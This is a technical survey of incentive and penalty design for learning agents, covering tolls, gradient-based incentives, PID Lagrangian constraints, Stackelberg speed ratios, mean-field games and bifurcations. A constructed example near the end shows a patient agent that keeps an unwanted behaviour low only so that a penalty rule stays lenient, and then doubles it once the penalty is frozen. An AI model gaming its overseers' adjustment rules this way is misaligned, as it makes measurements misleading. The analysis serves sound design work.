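The toll rule of Maheshwari and colleagues is an instance of a more general one. Agent i chooses a number x_i, bears a cost ℓ_i(x), and pays λ_i for every unit of x_i (a negative λ_i is a subsidy). The operator wants to minimise a social cost Φ(x). The agent's *externality* is the part of the marginal social cost that it doesn't bear itself:

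e_i(x) = ∂Φ/∂x_i − ∂ℓ_i/∂x_i.

In every round the operator computes this at the agents' current policies and moves the payment a small step toward it:

λ_i ← (1 − β)λ_i + βe_i(x).

At a fixed point, neither the policies nor the payments change, so λ_i = e_i(x). Agent i's total marginal cost is then ∂ℓ_i/∂x_i + e_i(x), which equals ∂Φ/∂x_i, the marginal social cost. The condition for a Nash equilibrium is therefore the same as the condition for a minimum of Φ. Since Φ is strictly convex, it has only one minimum, x†. The fixed point is therefore socially optimal and unique, with policies x† and payments e(x†).

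The proof assumes that every list of payments has exactly one equilibrium, which moves smoothly as the payments change. The agents may use any learning rule that converges to this equilibrium when the payments are fixed. An earlier version of the work, *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022), states that the scheme can't converge if the agents fail to settle under fixed payments. This requirement excludes the plain inspection game.

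Maheshwari and colleagues prove global convergence to the optimal fixed point when solutions of the slow equation dλ/dt = e(h(λ)) − λ converge to it from every starting point and everything stays bounded. If solutions converge only from nearby starting points, the payments and policies must start close to the fixed point, and the step sizes and their ratio β/α must stay below certain limits.

They verify the global condition for a class of games in which each agent's marginal cost is a weighted sum of all the agents' strategies. If M is the matrix of weights, the equilibrium is h(λ) = −M⁻¹λ. When Φ is half the squared distance from a target profile, the slow equation is dλ/dt = −M⁻¹(λ − λ†), where λ† is the optimal payment. They require M to be symmetric and positive definite, but for agents that follow their gradients, the slow equation in this example is stable whenever the agents themselves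 are, because the eigenvalues of M and M⁻¹ have real parts of the same sign.

They prove only local convergence for general road networks, and assume that under the optimal tolls travellers use every route tied for cheapest.

In general, the operator must also know each agent's marginal cost at the current policies. On roads, it needs to know only the traffic and how steeply travel time rises with it. For energy users whose private costs depend only on their own consumption, it needs only the slope of the public cost.

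### Following the gradient through the equilibrium

A designer with an objective f(λ, x) could instead go straight downhill on F(λ) = f(λ, h(λ)), the objective after the agents have responded. By the chain rule,

∇F(λ) = ∂f/∂λ + h′(λ)ᵀ · ∂f/∂x.

The difficult term is h′(λ), the response of the equilibrium to the parameter. At an equilibrium where the agents' gradients are zero, v(h(λ), λ) = 0. Differentiating this gives

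h′(λ) = −(∂v/∂x)⁻¹ · ∂v/∂λ.

To use these formulas exactly, the designer would have to recompute the equilibrium before every change of λ. In *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) instead evaluate the formulas at the agents' current policies, and let the agents and the designer each take one step per round. The estimated gradient is wrong at first and improves as the tracking error shrinks.

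Liu and colleagues prove convergence when each λ has a unique equilibrium with a sufficiently strong pull toward it, the matrix ∂v/∂x is safely invertible, and F is strongly convex. If policies are unconstrained, step sizes proportional to k^(−2/3) for the agents and 1/k for the parameter make both squared errors fall at the rate k^(−2/3). If policies are probabilities, the rate drops to k^(−2/7), and halving the squared error takes about eleven times as many updates instead of about three. The designer must also mix a shrinking share of uniform play into each policy to keep it off the boundary. Without this mixing, the method failed after a few iterations in their simulation of tolls on 20 links of the Sioux Falls road network.

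In a simulated emissions tax on 100 firms, their method took 2.1 seconds, while two methods that solved for the equilibrium at every step took 11.3 and 71.6 seconds. It needed more iterations, but each took far less time.

The convexity assumption is harder to accept because it concerns F, not f. Even when the objective is convex in the agents' behaviour, h can make F nonconvex. Without convexity, Liu and colleagues guarantee only a local minimum, and a game constructed by Maheshwari and colleagues shows how weak this guarantee may be. One unit of traffic chooses between two roads, and the travel time on each road equals the traffic on it. With tolls λ₁ and λ₂, the share on road 1 is (1 + λ₂ − λ₁)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. Total travel time is lowest, at 1/2, when the tolls are equal. If the tolls are 3 and 0, everyone takes road 2 and the total is 1. The rule then stops adjusting the tolls,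 because a small change to either one does not change anyone's route and the gradient is therefore zero. The same happens whenever the tolls differ by more than 1.

The externality rule does not get stuck at the same starting point. An extra driver on either road delays the others by an amount equal to the traffic already there, which is 0 on road 1 and 1 on road 2. The toll on road 1 therefore falls from 3 toward 0, while the toll on road 2 rises from 0 toward 1. After about 0.7/β updates, the tolls are 1.5 and 0.5, and traffic starts to return to road 1. Both tolls then converge to 1/2.

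The gradient rule works from any starting tolls that differ by less than 1, so the counterexample is less serious than the number of bad fixed points suggests. But the same problem arises wherever a parameter has already driven the agents' behavior to a limit, such as choosing an action with probability 0.

### The social-gradient method

Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, drop the derivative h′(λ) altogether. With payments λ_i per unit of x_i as before, their update is

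λ ← λ + β∇Φ(x).

If increasing x_i would raise the social cost, the operator raises the charge on x_i. The operator does not need to know the agents' costs or how the equilibrium responds to the charge.

The rule works because of a property of strongly monotone games. When the operator raises a set of charges in proportions w, the equilibrium moves by h′(λ)w, and the product wᵀh′(λ)w is always negative. Agents may react to each other in complicated ways, and some may even do more of what the operator charges them for, but on balance their policies move against the charges. With w = ∇Φ, the social cost changes at the rate

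∇Φᵀ · h′(λ) · ∇Φ < 0.

Each small update by the operator lowers the social cost, even though it doesn't follow the direction of steepest descent. The social cost itself is the Lyapunov function, so F no longer needs to be convex. Vasileiou and colleagues prove convergence to the optimum when the operator sees only the agents' current policies and updates on the slower timescale.

Besides strong monotonicity, the theorem requires Φ to be strongly convex, to depend only on the agents' behaviour, and to have its minimum strictly inside the range of possible policies. The last condition matters in the two-road game, where the shares must add up to 1. The rule equalises the traffic there, but both components of ∇Φ equal 1 at the even split, so both tolls keep rising by β in every update indefinitely.

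The operator must also know a safe region of payments in advance and reject any update that would leave it. This region depends on the agents' private costs, so the method still needs some of the information it was meant to do without. Vasileiou and colleagues call this a necessary compromise and suggest that a conservative estimate of the region may be enough. Their simulations of a two-player game showed the usual trade-off between bias and speed. The agents' lag biased the payments when the timescales were too close, and the payments converged slowly when the timescales were too far apart.

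### Penalties that rise while a limit is broken

Often the developers have no social cost function to minimise, only a limit to enforce. Let C(x) be a measured cost, such as the rate of hazardous outcomes, and d the highest acceptable value. The standard approach subtracts λ(C(x) − d) from the agent's reward and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + β(C(x) − d)).

The penalty λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, and the pair of updates is a *primal-dual* method. If the process settles with λ above zero, the cost is exactly at its limit, and the developers did not have to choose the right penalty in advance.

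Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that this update is a form of integral control, since λ is a running sum of past excesses. They use this to explain why the cost often oscillates around its limit. While the cost is above the limit, λ can only rise, so it is highest just when the cost comes down to the limit. The cost then falls too far, λ declines until the agent is free to exceed the limit again, and the cycle repeats.

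A constructed example with one agent gives the sizes. Let z be the excess of the cost over its limit. Without a penalty the agent would rest at z = 1, and per unit of learning time (100 updates at α = 0.01),

dz/dt = 0.1(1 − z) − λ and dλ/dt = 0.01z.

The correct penalty is 0.1. Starting from z = 1 and λ = 0, the excess first reaches zero after about 2,400 updates, when the penalty is 0.13, and then falls to −0.16 before rising again. This overshoot occurs even though the penalty's step size is only a hundredth of the agent's, which might seem like ample separation.

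Combining the two equations gives d²z/dt² + 0.1·dz/dt + 0.01z = 0, the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The friction, 0.1, is the agent's own pull toward its resting point, and the stiffness, 0.01, is β/α. The system overshoots its target unless β/α is at most 0.1²/4, or 0.0025. A penalty that adapts 400 times as slowly as the agent wouldn't overshoot, but the agent would take about 7,800 updates to bring the excess down to 0.1. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs require a slow multiplier, but that it allows many harmful policies before it takes full effect.

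To fix this, they add a term proportional to the current excess. If the penalty in the example is 0.1z plus the running sum, the friction doubles to 0.2, the overshoot disappears, and the excess falls to 0.1 in about 2,300 updates. With these numbers, the penalty also happens to stay at exactly 0.1 throughout. The resting point doesn't move, because the extra term is zero there.

A derivative term responds to how fast the cost is changing, so the penalty can rise before the agent breaks the limit. The three terms together form a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Stooke and colleagues tested it with deep reinforcement learning on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. In one task where the ordinary multiplier and the cost oscillated throughout training, the controller damped the oscillation and kept the cost within its limit. They warn that the derivative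 term may cause instability. Noise is also a concern, because the proportional and derivative terms pass each measurement error directly into the penalty, while the integral term, a running sum, averages errors out. All of these experiments had a single agent.

*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out another problem with the running sum, which is that it grows rapidly when the limit is strict and training starts from an unsafe policy. The paper replaces the sum with a weighted average of past excesses, which keeps the penalty from growing too large. Once training settles, however, this average equals the current excess, so the penalty can stay above zero only if the agent keeps exceeding the limit. If the agent needs a penalty to stay at the limit, it can therefore get close to the limit but not meet it.

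Regularising the multiplier has the same effect. Suppose the update subtracts μλ from the measured excess, where μ is a small weight. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves, for a single agent, that the final policy exceeds each limit by exactly μ times the final multiplier. In the example with one agent, μ = 0.1 leaves an excess of about 0.01, which many developers would accept.

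### Constraints on several agents

When several agents share one objective, the constrained problem is much like the problem for a single agent. The usual assumption, Slater's condition, is that some joint policy satisfies the limit by a positive margin. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) establishes *strong duality* for cooperative agents, meaning that with the right multiplier, the best value of the penalised problem equals the best value of the constrained one. For a single agent, *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a bound on this multiplier. If a policy satisfies the limit by a margin ξ, the multiplier is at most the reward lost by switching to that policy from the best permitted one, divided by ξ. For example, if the margin is 0.1 and the switch loses 5 units of reward, the multiplier can't exceed 50. The bound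 grows without limit as the margin shrinks.

A multiplier that has settled at its optimal value doesn't show that the agents have reached an equilibrium that respects the limit. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) gives an example with two agents, two actions each and strong duality, where three joint policies maximise the penalised objective at the optimal multiplier. If both agents choose their first action, they respect the limit and neither gains by switching. If both choose their second action, they break the limit. If both randomise evenly, they respect the limit, but either could gain by switching alone.

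Recent methods for training many agents under constraints mostly address a practical difficulty, which is that no agent sees the whole system.

- In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent keeps its own multiplier, updates it more slowly than its value estimates, and never lets it exceed a preset maximum.
- *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) lets agents agree on multipliers by exchanging messages. The multiplier converges if its steps shrink. With the constant steps of the experiments, theory guarantees only that it stays near the optimum, though in the simulations it came close.
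- *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (2025) proves convergence to an approximately stationary policy, which small changes would barely improve. The approximation error is of order γ^((κ+1)/κ_p), where γ is the discount factor, κ is how far across the network an agent gathers information, and κ_p is how far its policy depends on neighbours. For κ = 9 and κ_p = 1, this is 0.35 at γ = 0.9 but 0.90 at γ = 0.99, leaving out constants.

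For agents with conflicting interests, the clearest guarantee comes from Chandak, Bistritz and Bambos (2024), in *Learning to Control Unknown Strongly Monotone Games*. A manager wants the agents' policies to satisfy linear constraints Ax = b, for instance a target load on each server in a data centre. It charges each agent for its contribution to the load and updates the prices by

λ ← λ + β(Ax − b).

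The price update depends only on the violation Ax − b, not on the agents' rewards or individual choices. In a strongly monotone game, these prices move the load toward satisfying the constraints, for the same reason that the social-gradient method descends. Chandak and colleagues prove that the agents converge with probability one to the set of equilibria that satisfy the constraints.

Convergence may be slow. The mean squared error shrinks at a rate close to t^(−1/4), so halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds. Chandak and colleagues trace this to the limits on each agent's actions, where agents stop responding to small price changes and the slow update no longer shrinks every error. Without such limits, the rate would be 1/t. *Finite-Time Bounds for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with Arbitrary Norm Contractions* (2025) covers the same kind of price update in strongly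 monotone games with shared linear constraints.

### Two feedback rules in the inspection game

Suppose the developers of the regularised inspection game, with τ = 0.1 and c = 0.2, want no more than 0.1 violations per round. They use the standard rule,

λ ← λ + β(p − 0.1).

At equilibrium the violation rate is

p = 0.15 + 0.1035/(1.01 + λ).

This falls as λ rises, so its slope has the right sign, but its value never falls below 0.15. The rule therefore raises the penalty λ by at least 0.05β in every update, and λ grows without limit.

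With β = 0.0001 and a starting penalty of 1, λ passes 8 after a million updates. By then violations have fallen only from 0.201 to 0.161 per round, while the monitor has cut its checking rate from 0.51 to 0.11 and undetected violations have risen from 0.098 to 0.143. The agents are stable at every penalty the developers started with or expected to need, but the penalty passes 19 after about 2.9 million updates. The agents' step size of 0.01 then exceeds the ceiling of 2τ/(τ² + 1 + λ), so they spiral outward instead of settling.

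The standard safeguards stop the multiplier from growing but don't solve the problem. If the developers cap the multiplier at 4, it stays at the cap and violations stay at 0.171, though a multiplier that stays at its cap is at least a useful warning sign. If they regularise the multiplier with μ = 0.01, it settles at about 6.4, with violations at 0.164.

Slater's condition holds here, because a joint policy in which the worker never violates meets the limit with room to spare, but it does not ensure that the agents will meet the limit. Cooperative agents would find such a policy. The worker and the monitor, however, maximise different rewards, and none of their *equilibria* meets the limit at any penalty.

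Now let the developers hold the penalty at 1 and adjust the cost of checking:

c ← c − β(p − 0.1).

At λ = 1 the equilibrium violation rate is 0.995c + 0.0025, so it changes almost one for one with c. The loop settles at c ≈ 0.098, with a violation rate of 0.1 and a checking rate of 0.52. At β = 0.0001 the distance to this point halves about every 7,000 updates. Undetected violations fall by half, to 0.048 per round. If a check still uses resources worth 0.2, the developers have to cover the difference between this and c, 0.102 per check or about 0.053 per round.

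The two rules use the same measurement and target. Once both agents have responded, only the checking cost can move the violation rate as far as the target, because it enters the monitor's payoff, while the penalty enters only the worker's. If the monitor received the fines, the original rule would settle at a penalty of about 1.02.

The developers could also reach the target by replacing the penalty with a charge on every violation, detected or not. The game is then strongly monotone, so the result of Chandak and colleagues applies, and the charge settles at 1.04 with violations at 0.1. The monitor never checks. But the developers would have to see every violation themselves to levy this charge, so they wouldn't need a monitor.

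The same difficulty affects measurement, because all these rules use p, the rate of all violations, and the developers may know only about the violations that the monitor caught. If they raise the penalty while *detected* violations exceed 0.1 per round, the penalty settles at about 1.06, with a true violation rate of 0.2. If they tighten the target to 0.05, the penalty settles at about 2.7, but the true rate falls only to 0.178, because most of the fall in detected violations comes from the monitor checking less.

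Before letting the parameter respond to the agents, a developer can hold it at two values, wait for the agents to settle at each, and compare the results. In the original game, this test would show that the penalty has no effect on violations. In the regularised game, the test could mislead. A straight line through the violation rates at penalties of 1 and 4 reaches 0.1 at a penalty of about 11, but the actual rate there is 0.159.

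## How relative speed selects the outcome

In the feedback rules above, slow adjustment gave the agents time to keep up. The relative speed of the two sides can also affect where they settle, because it influences which side adapts to the other.

In game theory, the two positions are called leader and follower. The follower takes the leader's choice as given and responds as well as it can, and the leader anticipates that response. The leader's payoff is U(λ, x) when it chooses λ and the follower chooses x. If the follower's best response to λ is h(λ), the leader chooses λ to maximise U(λ, h(λ)). The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, whereas at a Nash equilibrium each side treats the other's choice as fixed.

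### A game in which it pays to lead

In this constructed game, developers pay an agent a bonus λ for each unit of useful work x. Each unit is worth 1 to the developers, and the work costs the agent x²/2. The developers therefore earn (1 − λ)x, the agent earns λx − x²/2, and the agent's best response is h(λ) = λ.

If x is fixed, a higher bonus only costs the developers money, so their gradient is −x. If they follow it, they cut the bonus until the agent stops working. The only Nash equilibrium with a non-negative bonus is λ = x = 0, where both sides earn nothing. As leaders, the developers would instead maximise (1 − λ)λ and set the bonus at 1/2. The agent would then do half a unit of work, the developers would earn 0.25 and the agent would earn 0.125.

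Cutting the bonus more slowly doesn't help the developers, because the bonus still falls to zero. The process comes to rest only where both average updates are zero, a condition that doesn't depend on the step sizes. For fixed update rules, the speed ratio can change which resting points are stable, but it can't create new ones.

The developers have to change their rule to reach the Stackelberg equilibrium. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) adds a response term, (∂U/∂x) · h′(λ), to the leader's gradient, as the gradient-based incentive rules do. In the bonus game, the gradient becomes −x + (1 − λ), which is zero at λ = x = 1/2. The paper's leader also learns more slowly than the follower, so that the follower stays close to its best response.

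The response term requires a lot of computation for neural networks. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) omits it and relies on the difference in speed to reach a first-order stationary point. In the bonus game, omitting the term would lead back to a bonus of zero.

### A finite speed ratio in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, dropping the response term does not move the resting point. At the follower's best response, a small change in x does not affect the follower's payoff to first order. The leader's payoff is the negative of the follower's, so ∂U/∂x is also zero and the response term vanishes. The speed ratio then determines whether the players can settle at that point.

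Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, study a leader that lowers a function f by gradient steps while a follower raises it. In one of their examples each player controls two numbers. Half of that example, with its scale set to 1, is the game

f(λ, x) = −½λ² − λx − ¼x².

The follower's best response is x = −2λ, which gives f = ½λ², so the leader minimizes f at λ = 0. The point (0, 0) is a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because if x stayed at 0, the leader could lower f by moving λ in either direction.

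The updates are

λ ← λ + β(λ + x)

x ← x − α(λ + ½x).

The leader's own term pushes λ away from zero, and the follower's own term damps the motion. With two variables and small steps, the point is stable when the eigenvalues of the linearised updates have a negative sum and a positive product. Here the sum is β − α/2 and the product is αβ/2, so the equilibrium is stable only if α/β is above 2. At equal speeds, the players spiral away from it.

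With more variables, the sum of the eigenvalues doesn't determine stability, since strong damping in one direction can outweigh growth in another. Stability can change only when an eigenvalue reaches the imaginary axis, and then some pair of eigenvalues sums to zero (a zero eigenvalue counts as a pair with itself). Fiez and Ratliff build a larger matrix whose eigenvalues are these pairwise sums. Its determinant is a polynomial in the speed ratio, and for a Stackelberg equilibrium of the kind they consider, the largest positive root is the threshold. If the polynomial has no positive root, the equilibrium is stable at every ratio.

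They prove that a point is stable at all ratios above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local min-max point. At such a point, f curves downward in x, and after the follower's response it curves upward in λ. (The theorem leaves out points where either curvature vanishes.)

A high enough ratio also removes resting points that are not equilibria. Half of another example by Fiez and Ratliff is

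f(λ, x) = ¼λ² + ½λx + ⅛x².

The follower wants f to be large, so at λ = 0 its worst possible choice is x = 0. Yet at equal speeds the players converge to (0, 0), and they move away from that point only when the follower is more than twice as fast as the leader.

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) had already shown that, as the ratio tends to infinity, the stable points coincide with local min-max points, apart from degenerate cases. In that limit the eigenvalues split into a fast group, which depends on how f curves in x, and a slow group, which depends on how f curves in λ after the follower's response. The existence of a finite threshold for any one strict min-max point follows almost immediately from these limits. Fiez and Ratliff's more useful addition is a way to calculate the threshold. The calculation requires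 the second derivatives of f at the equilibrium, which developers rarely know before training. The guarantee also covers only starting points near the equilibrium.

Raising the ratio far above the threshold slows learning. In the first of the two games, with α = 0.01, halving the distance to equilibrium takes about 840 updates at a ratio of 3, 340 at a ratio of 11, and 6,600 at a ratio of 100, where the leader barely moves. *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (2022) works out which ratio gives the fastest local convergence. Fiez and Ratliff also trained image-generating networks against networks that judged the images. They found that a difference in speed could improve the results, but the best ratio depended on the strength of regularisation.

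No speed ratio stabilises the plain inspection game, because its eigenvalues stay imaginary for any two step sizes. The theorem doesn't apply because each agent's payoff is linear in its own policy.

The monitor could still gain by leading. At a penalty of 1, it could hold its checking rate just above 0.5, so that the worker does best by never violating. The monitor's average cost would then fall from 0.20 per round to about 0.10. At a penalty of 4, a rate just above 0.2 would be enough, and the cost would be about 0.04. A higher penalty doesn't reduce violations when both agents treat each other as fixed, but it would let a leading monitor prevent all violations with less checking.

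Slow gradient updates don't make the monitor a leader, because it still checks less once violations stop. To lead, it would have to compare the costs of different checking rates after the worker has responded to each. With a penalty of 1, the worker stops violating at a checking rate of 0.52 and the monitor's cost is 0.104, while at a rate of 0.48 the worker always violates and the cost is 0.616. With α = 0.01, the worker may need 2,500 updates to complete either response, so a monitor that compared the two rates sooner could choose the wrong one.

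### Choosing who leads by choosing how often to update

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies people who change their behaviour to get a better score from a predictive model. Earlier work treated the organisation that deploys the model as the leader. Zrnic and colleagues let it choose whether to lead or follow by how often it updates the model.

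Their running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers adapt to it, and the organisation can judge each filter by how it performs after they have adapted. If the organisation retrains the filter every few hours while spammers change their emails once a week, a spammer's results depend mostly on the retrained filter. The spammer should choose emails that will produce a favourable filter after retraining, which makes the spammer the leader.

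The slower side leads here only because it learns from results that include the other side's response. The slow organisation makes a small random change to its model, waits for people to adapt, measures its loss and adjusts the model, without ever needing to compute h′(λ). Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the loss after adaptation is a convex function of the model, the average excess loss over T updates shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many updates. In the reverse case, they assume that the slow agents learn to do well against the retrained model; agents that responded only to the current model would not be leading.

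Both sides may prefer the agents to lead. In one of the paper's examples, an organisation predicts an outcome by linear regression, and agents can shift their features by up to B to raise their predicted outcome. Suppose B = 2 and the true coefficient vector has length 1. If the organisation leads, agents use the full shift whatever the model is, so the organisation shrinks its coefficients to a fifth of their true size. Its loss rises by 0.4 above the unavoidable noise, and the agents raise their predictions by 0.4. If the agents lead, they stop at a shift of 1, because a larger shift would make the retrained model rely less on their features. The organisation's extra loss is then 0.25, and the agents gain 0.5. When B is at most 1, who leads makes no difference.

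### Competitive and cooperative solutions in large populations

*Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems* (Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière, 2020) applies a similar idea to populations so large that no single agent affects the whole. Problems of this kind have two natural solutions. In the competitive solution, a Nash equilibrium, each agent does what is best for itself given the population's behaviour. In the cooperative solution, a planner chooses one policy for everybody, taking into account its effect on the population.

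In a constructed example, each agent can act cleanly at a cost of 0.3 or pollute at no cost, and every agent also bears a cost equal to the share m of agents who pollute. Polluting saves an agent 0.3 whatever m is, so everyone pollutes in the competitive solution and bears a cost of 1, while everyone acts cleanly in the cooperative solution and bears a cost of 0.3.

The algorithm estimates the cost of each action and the distribution of the population. If the population estimate changes more slowly, the agent learns its best response to a nearly fixed population, which leads to the competitive solution. If the cost estimates change more slowly, the population has time to adjust to each policy, and Angiuli and colleagues argue that this leads to the cooperative solution. They compared the method's results with known solutions of both kinds for a benchmark problem.

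As in the bonus game, the speed ratio can't be the whole explanation, because identical average updates give the same resting points at every ratio. In the pollution example, one shared estimate of m adds the same amount to the cost of both actions, so with small steps the estimated cost of polluting is 0.3 lower than that of the other action at any ratio.

The later convergence proof in *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2023) confirms that something more is needed, since it uses two separate algorithms. The cooperative one keeps a different population estimate for each state-action pair, describing the population that would result if everyone in that state took that action. In the example, acting cleanly then has a cost of 0.3 + 0 and polluting has a cost of 0 + 1, so the agent learns to act cleanly.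 The original simulations probably worked with a single estimate because a fast estimate closely follows the agent's own recent states, so the costs the agent observes partly reflect its own behaviour.

An, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?*, analyse the original algorithm at constant learning rates. They use a Lyapunov function that combines the errors in both estimates to obtain a convergence result for every fixed ratio of the two rates. Earlier proofs covered only ratios tending to zero or infinity.

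### When developers lead and when agents do

Developers who adjust a parameter more slowly than the agents learn act as the leader only if their update rule accounts for the agents' response. They can include the response term in the rule or measure the effect of each change after the agents have settled. Liu and colleagues warn that skipping the equilibrium calculation to save time may leave the designer with a suboptimal solution.

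Measuring the effect of a change too early can lead to the wrong conclusion. In the bonus game, suppose the bonus is 0.2, the agent has settled and the developers earn 0.16. When they raise the bonus to 0.3, their payoff immediately drops to 0.14, because they pay more for the same work, but it rises to 0.21 once the agent has adapted. With α = 0.01, the payoff stays below 0.16 for the first 33 updates, and developers who judged the change in that period would go back to the lower bonus.

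The standard two-timescale theorem assumes that agents compute their gradients with λ held fixed. This excludes agents that learn across several adjustments of λ and can gain by influencing the next one. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-share drivers who all went offline together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the shortage, and came back when fares had risen.

The following constructed example shows how this changes the outcome. An agent earns (1 − λ)x − x²/2 from an unwanted behaviour x, where λ is a penalty per unit. With the penalty fixed, it would choose h(λ) = 1 − λ. The developers raise the penalty when x is above it and lower it when x is below:

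λ ← λ + β(x − λ).

An agent that ignores this rule settles at x = λ = 1/2. A patient agent anticipates that more of the behaviour now will mean a higher penalty later, so it maximises (1 − x)x − x²/2 and settles at x = λ = 1/3. The developers see less of the unwanted behaviour, but only because their rule is still running. If they freeze the penalty at 1/3 and the agent keeps learning, the behaviour rises to h(1/3) = 2/3, twice what they measured. Before the freeze, the tracking error stayed at 1/3 although neither variable was moving, so adjusting the penalty more slowly would not have removed the error for a fully patient agent.

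For an agent that discounts the future, slower adjustment does help. Suppose there is one round per update, β = 0.0001, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor γ per round. With γ = 0.99, it looks only about 100 rounds ahead, while the penalty takes about 10,000 rounds to respond, so it settles at x ≈ 0.498, almost as if it ignored the rule. With γ = 0.9999, it looks about 10,000 rounds ahead and settles at 0.4. The incentive disappears if the agent never learns from rewards that come after the next adjustment, for example because training consists of separate episodes and λ changes only between them.

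## When the equilibrium vanishes or loses stability

The bound on the agents' lag, ℓδ/(αμ), depends on the speed δ of the parameter, the strength μ of the agents' pull toward equilibrium, and the slope ℓ of the equilibrium map. Reducing δ keeps the lag small only while μ stays above zero and ℓ stays finite. At some parameter values, μ falls to zero. Beyond such a value, the nearby equilibrium either no longer exists or repels the agents, and changing the parameter more slowly only delays their departure.

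A bifurcation is a parameter value at which an equilibrium appears, vanishes or changes stability. Its type depends on the eigenvalues of J, the matrix of gradient slopes. As long as no eigenvalue is zero, J has an inverse and the equilibrium moves smoothly with λ. When a single eigenvalue reaches zero, J has no inverse, and typically a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge and vanish in what is called a *fold*. When a pair of complex eigenvalues reaches the imaginary axis, the equilibrium still exists, but the agents begin to circle away from it.

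Points where J has no inverse are rare. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (Harré, Harris and McCallum, 2019) recounts the economist Gérard Debreu's proof that the analogous configurations of a whole economy form a set of measure zero, so a configuration chosen at random is almost never one of them. But when developers move a parameter from one value to another, the path can still cross such a point.

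### How a fold happens

Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, study a population that chooses between an old technology and a new one. Each technology is worth more when more people use it, and the old one has an extra cost γ. If a share x of the population uses the old technology, it pays x − γ and the new one pays 1 − x. The agents estimate the value of each option from experience and choose at random, favouring the better option more strongly when the temperature T is low. With small steps, the share changes at the rate

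dx/dt = x(1 − x)[2x − 1 − γ − T ln(x/(1 − x))].

The first part of the bracket is the old technology's payoff advantage. The last term pulls the population toward an even split. The bracket is zero at a *quantal response equilibrium*, where everyone's random choices are a softened best response to everyone else's. At T = 0 the population has two stable equilibria, with everyone on the old technology or everyone on the new one, and an unstable one between them at x = (1 + γ)/2.

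The temperature is the slow parameter. The eigenvalue at an equilibrium is 2x(1 − x) − T, and for γ = 0.04 the formulas give these values:

| T | Stable, mostly old | Unstable | Stable, mostly new | Eigenvalue at the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.12 | −0.092 |
| 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.14 | −0.039 |
| 0.425 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0 |

A population above the unstable equilibrium returns to the old technology, and one below it moves to the new technology. As the temperature T rises, the unstable and upper equilibria approach each other, and a population between them is pulled back to the upper one more weakly. The two merge at T ≈ 0.425. Above that temperature, the only equilibrium left is the one where most people use the new technology, so the share using the old one drops from 69% to about 15%. Leonardos and colleagues use a drop of this size as their illustration.

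If T rises at a constant speed, the agents' lag near the fold is inversely proportional to T's remaining distance from the fold. The lag at T = 0.42 is about five times the lag at T = 0.40. A slower schedule therefore lets the agents follow the equilibrium closer to the fold, but no schedule lets them follow it past the fold.

The population moves away slowly just after the fold. If T stops at 0.435 and α = 0.01, the share takes roughly 12,000 updates to leave the region around 0.69. Developers who evaluate the population soon after the change could easily find nothing wrong. The delay also gives them time to correct the mistake, since the population recovers if they lower T again before the share falls below the boundary.

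Once the share has reached 15%, lowering T to its starting value of zero no longer restores the old behaviour, an effect called *hysteresis*. The boundary at T = 0 is 0.52, and the share is far below it, so everyone ends up on the new technology.

Leonardos and colleagues propose this as a deliberate way to abandon a wasteful technology, and they prove that it still works when bounded disturbances alter the learning process. But a developer who raises the temperature only to encourage exploration would cause the same jump unintentionally.

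### A condition that rules out folds

In a symmetric coordination game with two actions, a short calculation shows when there can be only one equilibrium. Suppose that if the other agent chooses action 1 with probability p, action 1 pays Kp − m more than action 2. With a weight w on all rewards, each agent chooses action 1 with probability

1/(1 + e^(−w(Kp − m)/T)).

This is the logistic function of w(Kp − m)/T, and its slope is never more than 1/4. A change in p therefore changes the agent's response by at most wK/(4T) times as much. If

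wK < 4T,

each agent's response moves by less than the change that caused it. Two different equilibria would have to be exactly as far apart after responding as before, which is impossible, so there is only one.

*Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi, 2026) applies this condition to agents that also incur a cost when they abandon the status quo. The cost changes m but not K, so it does not affect the condition.

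In the technology game, K = 2 and w = 1, which guarantees a single equilibrium for every T above 1/2. The fold for γ = 0.04 is at T = 0.425, so the condition is somewhat conservative. If T is fixed at 1 and the developers raise the reward weight w, a single equilibrium is guaranteed while w is below 2, and a second stable equilibrium appears at about w = 2.35.

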